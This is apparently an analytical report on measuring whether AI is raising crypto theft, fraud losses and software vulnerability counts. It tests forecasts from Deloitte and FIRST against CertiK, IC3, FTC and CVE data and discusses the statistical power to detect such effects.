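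The argument about monthly dollar losses was correct on CertiK's figures, but only because 2025 included the Bybit theft. Adjusted losses averaged $322 million a month in 2025 and $221 million a month in the first half of 2026. Bybit contributed about $120 million to the 2025 average. Without it, that average would have been around $200 million, slightly below the average for the first half of 2026.

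The argument about the median is weaker than it sounds, because the median can fall while thieves take more.

The median loss per theft can fall without anyone being safer. Suppose thieves steal $1 million, $2 million and $9 million in one year, so that the median is $2 million. The next year they commit the same three thefts and also rob four small contracts of $100,000 each. Total losses rise by $400,000, but the median falls by 95%, to $100,000. AI would probably lower the median in the same way if it let attackers rob many contracts that were previously not worth the effort.

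Other data fit that reading. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the bug-bounty company Immunefi found a record 207 incidents in the first half of 2026, with less lost per incident. Unchained's *Crypto Lost $1.1 Billion Across 212 Exploits in H1 2026* (2026) reports that the security firm Blockaid counted 212, about 3.4 times as many as in the whole of 2025. That increase is so large that part of it probably comes from Blockaid getting better at spotting thefts.

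CertiK's figures differ on both points. Its count was flat, and its median rose from $89,026 in the first half of 2025 (CertiK's *Hack3D*, 2025) to $138,703 a year later. This is partly because phishing cases fell from 132 to 63. Incidents other than phishing and compromised wallets, a group that includes code flaws, rose by 39%, from 178 to 248.

Stephen Ajayi, an offensive security engineer at Hacken, took a position between Aráoz and Qureshi. He thought the hype was ahead of the incident data but warned against confusing "not dominant yet" with "not coming". This is a fair objection to treating six quiet months as a refutation, but it can't be proved wrong without a date by which the thefts should have come.

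### Why one theft can change the verdict

Losses from crypto theft are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few very large events make up most of the total. Beyer examined 218 thefts between January 2022 and March 2026, totaling $7.76 billion. The largest accounted for 18.4% of the losses, the eight largest for 50.6%, and the twenty largest, about 9% of the thefts, for 71.4%.

Averages are therefore a poor guide to a typical theft. The average loss from phishing in Beyer's data is $126 million, while the median is $6.5 million. For attacks on bridges, which move assets between blockchains, the average is $148 million and the median is $3.5 million. Annual totals vary widely for the same reason. Beyer recorded losses of $2.91 billion for 2022, $1.08 billion for 2024 and $2.36 billion for 2025, although the number of thefts only ranged from 45 to 59 a year.

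Past data do not set a reliable upper limit on losses. Beyer's list ends seven months before the Binance theft, which was worth about 81% as much as all 218 thefts on the list combined.

*Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) reports losses of $8.74 billion for the year so far, up from $2.51 billion in 2025. Without Binance, the 2026 figure would be about $2.44 billion, slightly below the 2025 total with two months of the year left. CertiK's dashboard also shows losses above 2025's with Binance included and below them without it.

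| Monthly measure | 2025 | January to September 2026 | January to October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average adjusted loss | $322 million | $245 million | $592 million |
| Median adjusted loss | $174 million | $141 million | $203 million |
| Average number of incidents | 67 | 74 | 76 |

Qureshi was right about average losses until the end of September, but wrong by the end of October. The Binance theft barely changed the incident count, because it was one of 96 incidents in October. It would barely change the median theft either, since adding one theft to a ranked list of several hundred moves the midpoint by only half a place.

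The median month in the table, which is different from the median theft, did change sides. The table has only nine or ten months to rank, so adding any above-average month can move the median a long way. October would probably have done this even without Binance, because CertiK's other incidents totaled roughly $300 million before recoveries.

The Binance theft is important because its victims lost more than anyone else in the history of cryptocurrency, but a single theft is weak evidence about a trend. A forecaster who had bet on annual totals would have won or lost depending on whether one engineer's laptop was secure.

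### Could the series detect an extra $35 million a month?

Suppose AI adds $35 million to theft losses every month. The simplest test for this increase compares average monthly losses over twelve months with the average over the previous twelve. The test's statistical power is the probability that it would detect an increase of that size.

CertiK's adjusted losses in 2025 had a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the months spread around their average, of $420 million. Averaging over a year smooths out some of this, but the difference between two yearly averages still varies by chance. The typical size of that chance variation is the standard error:

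standard error = standard deviation × √(2 ÷ 12) = $420 million × 0.41 = about $171 million

Researchers usually want a test that gives a false alarm no more than 5% of the time and detects a real effect at least 80% of the time. To meet both conditions, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or $480 million a month. An extra $35 million a month is a fifth of one standard error, so the test would detect it about 5.5% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate.

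If monthly losses stayed as variable as they were in 2025, detecting a $35 million change with 80% power would take about 188 years of data before the change and another 188 after it, so waiting for more data is impractical.

The smallest detectable increase is large partly because of the Bybit theft. In the calmer months from January to September 2026, the standard deviation was $198 million. Using those months lowers the smallest detectable increase to $226 million a month and raises the power to detect a $35 million increase to 7%. Including October raises the smallest detectable increase to about $1.3 billion.

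These formulas work best when monthly figures follow a bell curve, and the monthly theft figures do not. Analysts often take logarithms of such figures, so that the test compares ratios and extreme months count for less. With the 2025 data, typical losses would then have to grow by a factor of about 2.7 before a year of data could reliably show the increase. Adding $35 million to the 2025 average would raise it by 11%.

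A flat total would therefore be no evidence against an effect of $35 million a month, but it would be good evidence against continued rapid doubling. If the effect doubled every 1.3 months, it would grow from $35 million to $480 million a month in about five months, and an increase that large would soon be visible even in this noisy series.

### Comparing the alternatives

Incident counts can reveal considerably smaller percentage increases. CertiK recorded an average of 67 incidents a month in 2025, with a standard deviation of 14. The same calculation gives a smallest detectable increase of 16 incidents a month, or 24%.

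A count of thefts can reliably detect an extra $35 million a month in losses only if the money is taken in many thefts. At CertiK's median loss of $138,703, that would mean about 250 extra thefts a month, an obvious increase. At the average loss of $3.8 million, it would mean only nine, and a year of counts would have about a 36% chance of detecting the increase. If the money came from one theft the size of Balancer's every three or four months, the increase would be undetectable in the count.

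The actual number of incidents has risen, but not by enough to support a firm conclusion. CertiK recorded 823 from January to November 2026, up 12% from 734 in the same months of 2025. The increase was larger in the third quarter, when incidents rose 42% from a year earlier, from 180 to 255. That increase would pass a standard significance test if the quarter had been chosen in advance, but choosing it afterwards makes a false alarm more likely. November's count was slightly lower than a year earlier.

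A trimmed total leaves out a fixed number of the largest thefts in every period. The ten largest thefts PeckShield had recorded by the end of October made up 92.3% of its $8.6 billion total, according to InternetUA. The rest came to about $660 million, or $66 million a month. If the Binance theft had not happened, the eleventh-largest theft would have moved into the top ten and been left out of the trimmed total. The trimmed total would then have fallen by at most $28.9 million, the value of the tenth-largest theft.

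An extra $35 million a month, spread over many smaller thefts, would be an increase of about half from $66 million. But if AI mainly helps attackers carry out a few enormous thefts, trimming would remove the losses the forecast was about. A reasonable compromise is to count every theft but cap each at $10 million, which would keep the Binance theft in the series without letting it dominate the result.

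Losses from code flaws alone come closest to what the smart-contract benchmarks measure. CertiK attributes $151.6 million to them in the first half of 2026, from 204 incidents. That averages $25 million a month, so an extra $35 million a month would more than double the average. But this series is also heavy-tailed. CertiK's figure rose from $5 million in April 2025 to $229.6 million in May, according to Digital Money Box's *CertiK Says $302M Lost to Web3 Scams, Hacks, and Exploits in May* (2025).

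A rough calculation for the narrower series assumes a year with one month like May 2025, one month with a $120 million theft like Balancer's, and ten months with losses of $5 million each. The standard deviation of monthly losses is then about $70 million, and the power to detect an extra $35 million a month is 23%, which is four times the power with total losses but still low.

| Measure | Smallest increase a year of data can reliably show | Effect of the Binance theft | Main weakness |
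|---|---|---|---|
| Total losses | $480 million a month | Reverses the verdict | A few thefts decide it |
| Number of incidents | 16 a month | Adds one | Ignores size and depends on detection |
| Median theft | Needs a list of individual thefts | Almost none | Falls when small thefts increase |
| Trimmed total | Needs a list of individual thefts | Under $29 million over ten months | Discards the largest thefts |
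| Code-flaw losses | About $80 million a month (rough) | None, if correctly classified | Still heavy-tailed |

For a forecast about AI and smart contracts, the best main measure is the number of code-flaw thefts above a fixed dollar size. The minimum size matters because trackers keep getting better at finding tiny thefts, which would otherwise make theft appear to be rising. Capped losses from the same thefts make a good second measure because they would reveal a shift towards richer targets. The median and gross total are worth publishing next to the count, but neither should be used alone to judge the forecast.

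Calculating any of this requires a list of individual thefts. SlowMist publishes one with an amount and a method for most events, but some entries, such as an October attack on a project called Diamante, have neither. The forecaster should decide beforehand whether to leave such cases out or wait for the details.

Small effects cannot be detected from counts of thefts, but many forecasts predict large ones. If the monthly number of thefts that exploit code flaws varies about as much as the number of incidents CertiK records, a year of data could be enough to reliably detect a rise of around 24%. That would be ample for testing a prediction that thefts will triple.

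## Measuring fraud from complaints and bank records

Unlike blockchain theft, most fraud leaves no public record. Fraud figures therefore depend on what victims do as well as what criminals do, and they contain little about the criminals' tools.

### Four ways to count fraud

| Source | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) | Complaints that victims file online | Victims who never notice or never complain |
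| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Consumers' reports to the FTC and to other bodies that share them | The same silent victims, and most fraud against companies |
| Banks' records, such as those UK Finance compiles | Payments that banks or their customers have identified as fraudulent | Much of the fraud that runs through cryptocurrency, cash or gift cards |
| Victimisation surveys | Answers from a random sample of people, whether or not they complained | Rare, very large losses, and frauds the victim never noticed |

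The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records losses of $20.877 billion across 1,008,597 complaints. That total is 26% higher than in 2024 and includes almost $1.6 billion lost by people outside the United States.

Some of these loss figures are badly incomplete. The 3,611 ransomware complaints total $32.3 million in losses, or about $9,000 each, whereas Murray and colleagues estimate that one successful attack on a mid-sized firm costs about $0.8 million. IC3 excludes lost business, staff time and outside help, and some firms report no loss.

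People also can't report a fraud they don't know about. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people caught up in cryptocurrency investment scams, and 78% of them did not know they were victims.

The FTC received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and over $12 billion the year before. Other government agencies pass reports to the FTC, so the same loss can appear in both American series, and adding them together could count it twice.

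Bank records separate two kinds of fraud. In unauthorised fraud a thief makes the payment, perhaps with stolen card details, and the bank often spots it without help. In authorised fraud the criminal talks the victim into making the payment, so the bank usually finds out only if the victim complains. Since October 2024 British payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised fraud by bank transfer. This gives victims a strong reason to complain, which raises recorded losses, and gives banks a strong reason to block suspicious payments, which lowers them. Both effects can occur without any change in AI misuse.

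Cryptocurrency also makes fraud harder to measure from bank data. Complaints that mention it account for $11.4 billion of the losses reported to IC3, more than half the total. In many of these cases, the bank's records may show only a customer's transfer to an exchange.

Surveys capture unreported losses but measure large ones poorly, because few respondents have had them. In 2025, 12,444 people aged 60 or over told IC3 they had lost more than $100,000, roughly one in 6,500 Americans of that age. A survey of 10,000 older people would include, on average, one or two of them. Even if the true number were seven times as high, the dollar estimate would depend largely on about a dozen respondents.

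Analysts sometimes correct complaint totals for under-reporting, and the corrections are large. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* gives the FTC's adjusted range for older Americans' losses as $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* multiplies IC3's losses by 7.1 and gets $148.2 billion for 2025. A fixed multiplier may give a better estimate of the scale of fraud, but it leaves the growth rate unchanged at 26%, so it doesn't help test a forecast of growth.

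### More fraud, more reporting or a different kind of fraud

HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* lists 859,532 complaints to IC3 for 2024. Complaints rose 17% in 2025 and the average loss per complaint rose 7%, to $20,699, so most of the 26% increase in reported losses came from extra complaints. There may have been 17% more victims, but complaints would also have risen 17% with no change in the number of victims if the share who complain had gone from 10% to 11.7%.

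Another problem with the FTC's series is that its sources change. According to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), the agency's fraud database gained 70 data sources and 32 member agencies in 2025. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* puts the number of sources at nearly 180. If both figures count the same thing, more than a third of the sources were new that year. Without the new sources, some of the frauds they reported would still have happened but would not have been counted.

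IC3's separate crime types moved in very different directions between 2024 and 2025.

| Crime type | Complaints | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | +52% | +32% |
| Government impersonation | +87% | +97% |
| Business email compromise | +16% | +10% |
| Phishing and spoofing | −1% | +208% |
| Goods not paid for or not delivered | +14% | −36% |
| Extortion | +3% | −14% |
| SIM swapping | −1% | −33% |

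Investment fraud had more victims, but their average loss fell from about $137,000 to $118,500. Phishing, in which a criminal poses as a real company to get passwords or card details, had fewer victims and a higher average loss.

Phishing complaints from people aged 60 or over rose 17-fold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while phishing complaints overall fell by 36%. A change in who complains, or in how IC3 sorts complaints, seems much more likely than criminals changing their targets that much in two years.

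In SIM swapping, a criminal persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to another handset. Losses from it fell from $48.8 million in 2023 to $17.4 million in 2025, even though AI voice cloning ought to make the deception easier. Phone companies may have improved their checks, but a forecast that AI would raise losses from every kind of deception would still have been wrong.

Fraud has also changed in form for reasons that may not involve AI. Reported losses to scams on social media were eight times higher in 2025 than in 2020 (FTC, *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher*, 2026). ConsumerAffairs attributes much of the increase among older people to more victims reporting losses of $100,000 or more.

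Cryptocurrency scams show a similar shift towards bigger payments. According to Chainalysis figures reported by Asia Times, the average payment to a scam rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025. Total takings rose from $12 billion to at least $14 billion, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to exceed $17 billion as it identifies more scam wallets. Dividing total takings by the average payment implies that the number of payments fell by 60% or more, so a count of payments would have shown a sharp fall in fraud in a year when the dollar total reached a record.

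### How a complaint gets the AI label

IC3 first published a count of AI-related complaints in its 2025 report, so there is no earlier count to compare it with. It recorded 22,364 such complaints, with $893 million in reported losses.

IC3's definition of an AI-related complaint is very broad, covering any complaint whose information "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3 uses the label only for tracking and can add it once the complaint has a crime type. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add details such as the crime type and a corrected loss, but the FBI describes no check on whether the criminal used AI.

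A victim who writes that the caller's voice sounded computer-generated would therefore qualify. Based on the wording, someone who put their savings into a fake AI trading robot would also qualify, even if the fraudsters typed every message themselves. This could matter a lot because investment fraud accounts for $632 million, or 71%, of the labelled losses.

The label rarely appears on crimes where the victim cannot see the criminal at work. Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints have it, and those 16 have no recorded losses. A company whose files have been locked cannot tell whether a chatbot helped write the malware.

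IC3's tables are also inconsistent. Labelled complaints add up to 13,496 across the crime types, nearly 9,000 fewer than the published total. One table lists 7,623 complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency, while another lists 8,712.

At first sight, labelled frauds look twice as costly as the others. Separating the crime types removes most of that difference.

| Average loss per complaint | With AI label | Without |
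|---|---|---|
| All complaints | $39,900 | $20,300 |
| Investment fraud | $145,100 | $116,800 |
| Business email compromise | $224,100 | $122,500 |
| Tech support scams | $33,900 | $44,800 |
| Romance and similar scams | $30,400 | $40,400 |
| Everything except investment fraud | $14,500 | $13,000 |

Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 19% of labelled complaints and 7% of the rest. For tech support and romance scams, losses are smaller in labelled complaints than in unlabelled ones. The large gap for business email compromise, where a criminal poses as a boss or supplier to redirect a payment, is based on only 135 labelled complaints.

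### Neither a floor nor a ceiling

AI-labelled losses are 4.3% of IC3's total. Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025, so AI-labelled losses would account for only about a fifth of the increase even if all of them were new. Victims did not mention AI in the complaints behind the other roughly $3.4 billion.

SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article on a cybersecurity news site, calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling" because good fakes go unnoticed, which is surely true of some. The FBI similarly argues that many victims do not realise AI may be involved, since investment fraud cost over $8 billion but only $632 million of that had the AI label. But the gap could also exist because most investment scammers did not use AI.

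The figure isn't strictly a lower bound on the use of AI in fraud, since some victims wrongly suspect AI was involved. It is a much less reliable lower bound on the harm AI causes, because a fraud that used AI might have worked without it. For example, a romance scammer who uses a chatbot to polish messages might have taken the same money with clumsier ones.

Hypothetical percentages show how much estimates of AI-caused losses can vary. Suppose 80% of the labelled losses really involved AI, and a third of those would not have happened without it. AI then caused $238 million of the labelled losses. Suppose AI also played an unnoticed part in 30% of the unlabelled losses, about $6 billion. If 5% of that $6 billion would not have been lost without AI, AI caused $538 million of losses in total, well below the labelled figure. If the share was 20%, the total was $1.4 billion. Criminals use AI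 equally often in both cases, so even perfect detection of AI use would not show which total was right.

In a July summary, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, which is $893 million multiplied by 7.1. The multiplier adjusts for victims who do not complain, assuming that victims of AI fraud are as likely to complain as other fraud victims. It does not adjust for people who complain without noticing that AI was used, or for those who mistakenly blame AI.

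AI's share of losses is much larger when scams are counted by criminal rather than by complaint. Jakobson, in *AI-Enabled Crypto Scams Explode 200% in a Year*, reports a Chainalysis estimate that 60% of the money sent to known scam wallets went to scammers who use AI. In IC3's data, the AI label covers at most 6.5% of losses involving cryptocurrency. Both figures can be right, because Chainalysis's measure can include all the takings of a gang that uses AI anywhere in its business, while few of the gang's victims may have seen any sign of AI to report.

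### Do scammers who buy AI tools earn more?

Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that scams Chainalysis could link to AI took an average of $3.2 million each, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for the others.

Chainalysis classed a scam as AI-linked if its cryptocurrency wallets had a visible connection to Chinese vendors of AI tools. These vendors, many of them on the messaging app Telegram, sell face-swapping software, deepfakes and language models. Such a connection shows a purchase, which is better evidence of AI use than a victim's impression, but it doesn't show that the scammers used the tool on any particular victim or that the tool brought in the extra money.

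Chainalysis's comparison group of scams without AI would also include scams that use it, because many scammers, as Burns Koven acknowledges, buy AI through ordinary payment channels. If AI does increase scammers' takings, this would make the measured gap too small.

The size of the operation probably matters more. A large gang has more staff, more money to spend and more wallets for an investigator to trace, so it is more likely to buy AI tools and more likely to get caught buying them. Suppose 900 small scams take $0.5 million each and 100 large ones take $5 million each, and AI tools have no effect on how much a scam takes. If 30 of the small scams and 50 of the large ones buy the tools, the average buyer takes $3.3 million and the average non-buyer takes $0.74 million. The ratio is 4.4, almost the same as Chainalysis's.

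Burns Koven's other figures make this explanation more plausible. Scams that used phishing kits, ready-made sets of fake websites and messages, were 688 times "more effective in dollar terms" than regular scams. Those that bought social media accounts in bulk were 238 times more effective. Some of these kits probably cost less than $500, according to Asia Times. If buying one were enough to multiply a scammer's income by 688, every scammer would do it. It is more likely that big operations buy kits. The ratio of 4.5 is also much smaller than either of these.

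AI-linked scams had median revenue of $4,838 a day and received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, against $518 and 3.89 for other scams. That is roughly $138 per transfer for AI-linked scams and $133 for the others, although this calculation divides a median by an average. AI-linked scams therefore seem to have collected more payments rather than bigger ones. This fits Burns Koven's suggestion that AI helps scammers manage more victims at once, but gives little support to the further suggestion that AI makes the scams more persuasive. A gang with nine times the staff would also produce this pattern.

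Chainalysis could test this with data it already has, because blockchain payments are dated. It could compare each scam's revenue before and after its first purchase from an AI vendor, using scams of similar size that had not yet made such a purchase as a control group. A jump right after the purchase would be much stronger evidence than an average across scams of all sizes.

### Scoring Deloitte's forecast for 2027

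In 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Articles about AI fraud have repeated the forecast since, and two years of data are now available to test it.

Deloitte started from the 26 types of crime that IC3 tracks. Its specialists scored each type by how much generative AI might help criminals, then assumed a growth rate for each under conservative, base and aggressive adoption of AI. The method note doesn't include the scores or the rates. It also gives the growth rate as 32% a year, but going from $12.3 billion to $40 billion in four years requires 34%.

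The $40 billion figure comes from the aggressive scenario. The Daily Hodl (2024), a cryptocurrency news site, reports a base case of $30 billion, and Biometric Update reports a conservative case of about $22 billion.

Deloitte's starting point of $12.3 billion was evidently everything IC3 counted, with or without AI. IC3's losses for its 26 crime types in 2023 add up to $12.35 billion, and they include losses from ransomware, undelivered parcels and threats of violence. The Daily Hodl's description of the $12.3 billion as fraud from generative AI can't be right. The forecast is best read as a prediction of all reported losses if criminals adopt AI.

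On that reading, IC3 data can be used to test the forecast. The crime types in the 2025 report add up to $20.3 billion. With steady growth, the conservative scenario would have reached about $16 billion by then, the base case $19 billion and the aggressive one $22 billion, so actual losses fall between the base and aggressive cases. Reaching $40 billion would still take growth of about 40% a year for two more years.

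Someone who tested the forecast against losses labeled as AI-related would conclude that it had failed badly, because those losses would have to grow 45-fold from $893 million by 2027 to match it. Deloitte did not say which data series to test the forecast against or what result would count against it.

A correct forecast of total losses would also be weak evidence about AI's effect. Losses reported to IC3 rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $12.5 billion in 2023, or 44% a year, and much of that growth came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. At that rate, losses would have passed $50 billion by 2027. Even in Deloitte's aggressive scenario, losses grow more slowly than they did in those three years. Annual growth since 2020 has ranged from 21% to 64%, so an extra five percentage points from AI would be very hard to detect.

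A more specific prediction in the same article is easier to test. Deloitte estimated that losses from AI-generated email fraud could total about $11.5 billion by 2027 with aggressive adoption, and compared this with $2.7 billion for all business email compromise in 2022. At a constant annual growth rate between those figures, losses would have reached about $6.4 billion in 2025. IC3 recorded $3.05 billion that year, only 3% more than in 2023, and $30 million of it was labeled as involving AI. Total losses would have to nearly quadruple in two years to reach $11.5 billion.

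This is the clearest result in the fraud data, because language models made it easy to write a convincing email impersonating the boss. It is evidence against only the aggressive scenario, though, and banks and companies may have improved their defences at the same time. The FBI froze $679 million of suspect transfers in 2025, many in cases of this kind.

Deloitte has since forecast losses from authorised payment fraud alone, which rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028 in its baseline scenario. The forecast uses 20 of the FTC's 48 fraud categories, so a reader who knew which 20 could check it each year. It requires growth of only 16% a year. If the FTC keeps adding data sources as quickly as it did in 2025, recorded losses could grow that fast without any increase in fraud. Counting only reports from sources that were already contributing in 2024 would remove that problem.

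## Counting disclosed and exploited software flaws

Like the FTC's fraud series, catalogues of software flaws grow when more people contribute to them. By mid-November 2026, the year's CVEs, or publicly catalogued flaws, already numbered more than twice the total for 2025, but this does not mean software had become twice as dangerous.

### From a flaw in the code to an attack

A flaw can sit in a program for decades before anyone finds it. Whoever finds it may tell nobody, or may report it to the software's maker, who may fix it with or without publishing a CVE. Attackers exploit only a small fraction of disclosed flaws. The numbers of flaws that exist, are found, are disclosed and are exploited are therefore four different counts, and only the last is close to a measure of harm.

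Nobody can count all the flaws in a piece of code, but two teams searching it can estimate the number by comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws, the other finds 80, and 40 are on both lists. The second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 40% of all flaws, then its 80 flaws are 40% of a total of 200. The real number is probably higher, since both teams will tend to find the flaws that are easy to spot.

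Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic has shared its Mythos models since 7 April 2026, makes it possible to compare the other three counts. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and publishes the results.

| Anthropic's search of open-source software | Number by early November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 |
| Findings that outside security firms have checked | 6,376 |
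| Findings that Anthropic has reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
| Findings that maintainers have fixed | 629 |
| CVEs that credit Anthropic | 442 |
| Of those, CVEs with evidence of real attacks | 2 |

The first four rows are Anthropic's own figures, and the last two are VulnCheck's. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares the Anthropic figures with the criticism in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

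VulnCheck considers the project a failure because Anthropic's ledger marks only 217 of the 37,966 findings as fixed. Between early September and early November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings and just 15 fixes. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixes, including those by maintainers who never replied to the report. The choice of denominator affects the fix rate even more. Maintainers have fixed 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic told them about, or 12%, and they can't fairly be blamed for not fixing flaws that nobody has reported to them.

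Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real covers only the 17% of findings that outside firms have checked. It also counts as real duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. According to an analysis that Cornelißen takes from VulnCheck, Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high in severity, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

The ledger also leaves out many flaws. If Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to find a flaw in its own products and fixes it without disclosing it, the ledger doesn't include it.

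Human checking limits how quickly findings turn into disclosures. In a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft, AI tools produced thousands of raw findings in six open-source projects, which people reduced to 99 checked reports (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A big improvement in finding flaws could therefore take months to show up in the CVE count, and some of it might never appear there.

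### Scoring FIRST's forecast for 2026

On 11 February 2026 the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit body, predicted how many software flaws would be published as CVEs that year. Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026) gives the median forecast as 59,427, with a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673. The forecast covers recorded flaws rather than misuse, but its date, number, interval and public data source make it much easier to score than most predictions about AI crime.

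Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November. Another counter, CVE.ICU, showed 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. With seven weeks of the year left, VulnCheck's count was already 69% above FIRST's median forecast. FIRST's forecast for 2025 was off by 7.48%.

Simply extending the recent growth rate would have given a slightly better forecast. CVEs grew by about 27.5% a year on average between 2020 and 2025, and another year at that rate gives about 61,400.

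FIRST's interval still held in mid-November, but it was so wide that this deserves little credit. Its upper end was almost four times its lower end, and it covered any outcome from a 38% fall in CVEs from 2025 to a 144% rise. The ends are the median divided and multiplied by 1.98, which suggests a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On that curve, FIRST gave roughly a 10% chance that the year's total would pass 100,000.

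FIRST deserves credit for admitting how uncertain it was and for saying that 70,000 to 100,000 CVEs were entirely possible. A security team that took this seriously would have planned for a very busy year. But FIRST did not predict the surge, because its median forecast was 59,427, meaning it thought a lower total was as likely as a higher one. A single year can't show whether its 90% intervals contain the actual total 90% of the time.

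The year's total is more likely than not to finish above the interval, although differences between the sources' counts make this uncertain. To pass the interval's upper end of 117,673, the year needed another 17,451 CVEs after 13 November, or about 364 a day. August averaged 346 a day by Google's count, but the pace seems to have risen since then. CISA put the year's total at just over 67,000 in late September. Even if that figure was three weeks old, the average from then to 13 November was around 460 a day.

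### A second baseline

FIRST's February forecast was 59,427 CVEs for the year, but *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) gives it as 43,757. The update says that CVEs from January to April were 46% above the forecast, and reviews of the forecast often quote this much larger early miss.

The 43,757 figure is the sum of the twelve monthly predictions in Gamblin's review, and the review does not mention the higher median. The monthly predictions may have come from a separate model. They imply a 9% fall from 2025, which seems inconsistent with a forecast that FIRST publicised as record-breaking.

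The size of the overshoot in those months depends on the baseline. Gamblin counted 20,293 CVEs by the end of April, 46% more than the 13,873 in the monthly predictions. Scaling those predictions up to total 59,427, FIRST's published median for the year, raises the expected number to about 18,800 and reduces the overshoot to 8%.

Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) reports that FIRST's June update raised the projection to about 66,000. Gamblin co-wrote the update, which evidently used the lower baseline. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) repeats the update's statement that volume was running more than 46% above the original forecast, although the new projection is only 11% above the original 59,427.

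By late September, the year's CVE count had already passed the June projection. Gamblin's revised model, which gave almost the same total, projected 5,499 CVEs for August, but Google counted 10,740. The model extends recent patterns, and its data stopped on 30 April, three weeks after Glasswing began. Gamblin warned that the projection assumed the current pattern of publication would continue, but the warning was about a slowdown once GitHub ran out of old flaws to catalogue.

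### What drove the early rise

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, published 785 CVEs from January to April 2025 and 4,313 in the same months of 2026. According to Gamblin, GitHub had enlarged the team that publishes CVEs and was assigning CVE identifiers to old flaws that previously had only GitHub identifiers. VulnCheck's count rose from 26 to 837 after it began issuing identifiers for flaws that no other body had claimed.

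Together they added 4,339 entries, about two-thirds of the 6,420 excess over the monthly predictions, though Gamblin says this increase explains almost all of the excess. The increase is also measured from 2025 to 2026, while the excess is measured against a 2026 forecast that may already have included some growth at both bodies.

GitHub's own account differs a little. In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity reports GitHub as saying that its increase was spread across many reporters and projects. That could mean many people had begun finding flaws with AI, but a backlog of old flaws would also involve many reporters and projects. The dates on GitHub's original advisories would settle the matter, because a CVE assigned in 2026 to an advisory from 2023 catalogues an old flaw, whatever tool the finder used.

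Gamblin then estimated how many of these entries defenders would need to act on quickly. An entry counted as "actionable" if it was in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws or if a standard scoring system gave it more than a 10% chance of being exploited soon. For May to December, Gamblin's models projected 7,773 entries from GitHub, 47 of them actionable, and 3,027 from VulnCheck, 22 of them actionable, which is under 1% in each case.

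These shares are projections, and they depend on CISA's list, which is short. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers to see what attackers try. In the first half of 2026, attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against these computers, and CISA had listed only 12 of those flaws. But even if Gamblin's share were five times too low, more than 96% of the new entries would not have been urgent.

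### How much of the growth comes from AI

In May, Gamblin estimated that AI had found less than 1% of the year's CVEs. In November, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI was driving "a majority of what we're seeing". Their claims differ partly because the fastest growth came after April. The rest of the difference comes mostly from how people decide that AI found a flaw.

One way to count flaws found with AI is by who is credited with finding them. VulnCheck searches CVE records, security advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's ledger for flaws credited to Anthropic. It had found 442 by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's CVEs. These are well documented, but the count misses flaws that programmers find with Claude and report under their own names. It also misses flaws found with other companies' models, unless a separate list covers them. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H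 2026* (2026) combines the Anthropic credits with a list from the University of California, Berkeley, and counts 1,061 flaws attributed to AI. That is around 3% of the CVEs published in the first half of the year, assuming all 1,061 date from then.

The other way is to infer AI's role from a sudden rise in a company's output. The Next Web (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, against 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft fixed a record 622 and credited AI with the surge. Garrity lists rises by May of 563% for Google's Chrome browser, 181% for VMware and 170% for Apache. This method doesn't need AI to be credited on individual CVEs, but it attributes the whole rise to AI, including any part caused by extra staff or a change in how the company groups its flaws.

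How a vendor groups bugs can greatly affect its CVE count. Anthropic's models found 271 bugs that Mozilla fixed in one Firefox release, but Mozilla published only 176 CVEs from January to April, up from 73, so many of the bugs must have shared a CVE or had none. If Mozilla had given each bug its own CVE, the increase would have been several times as large.

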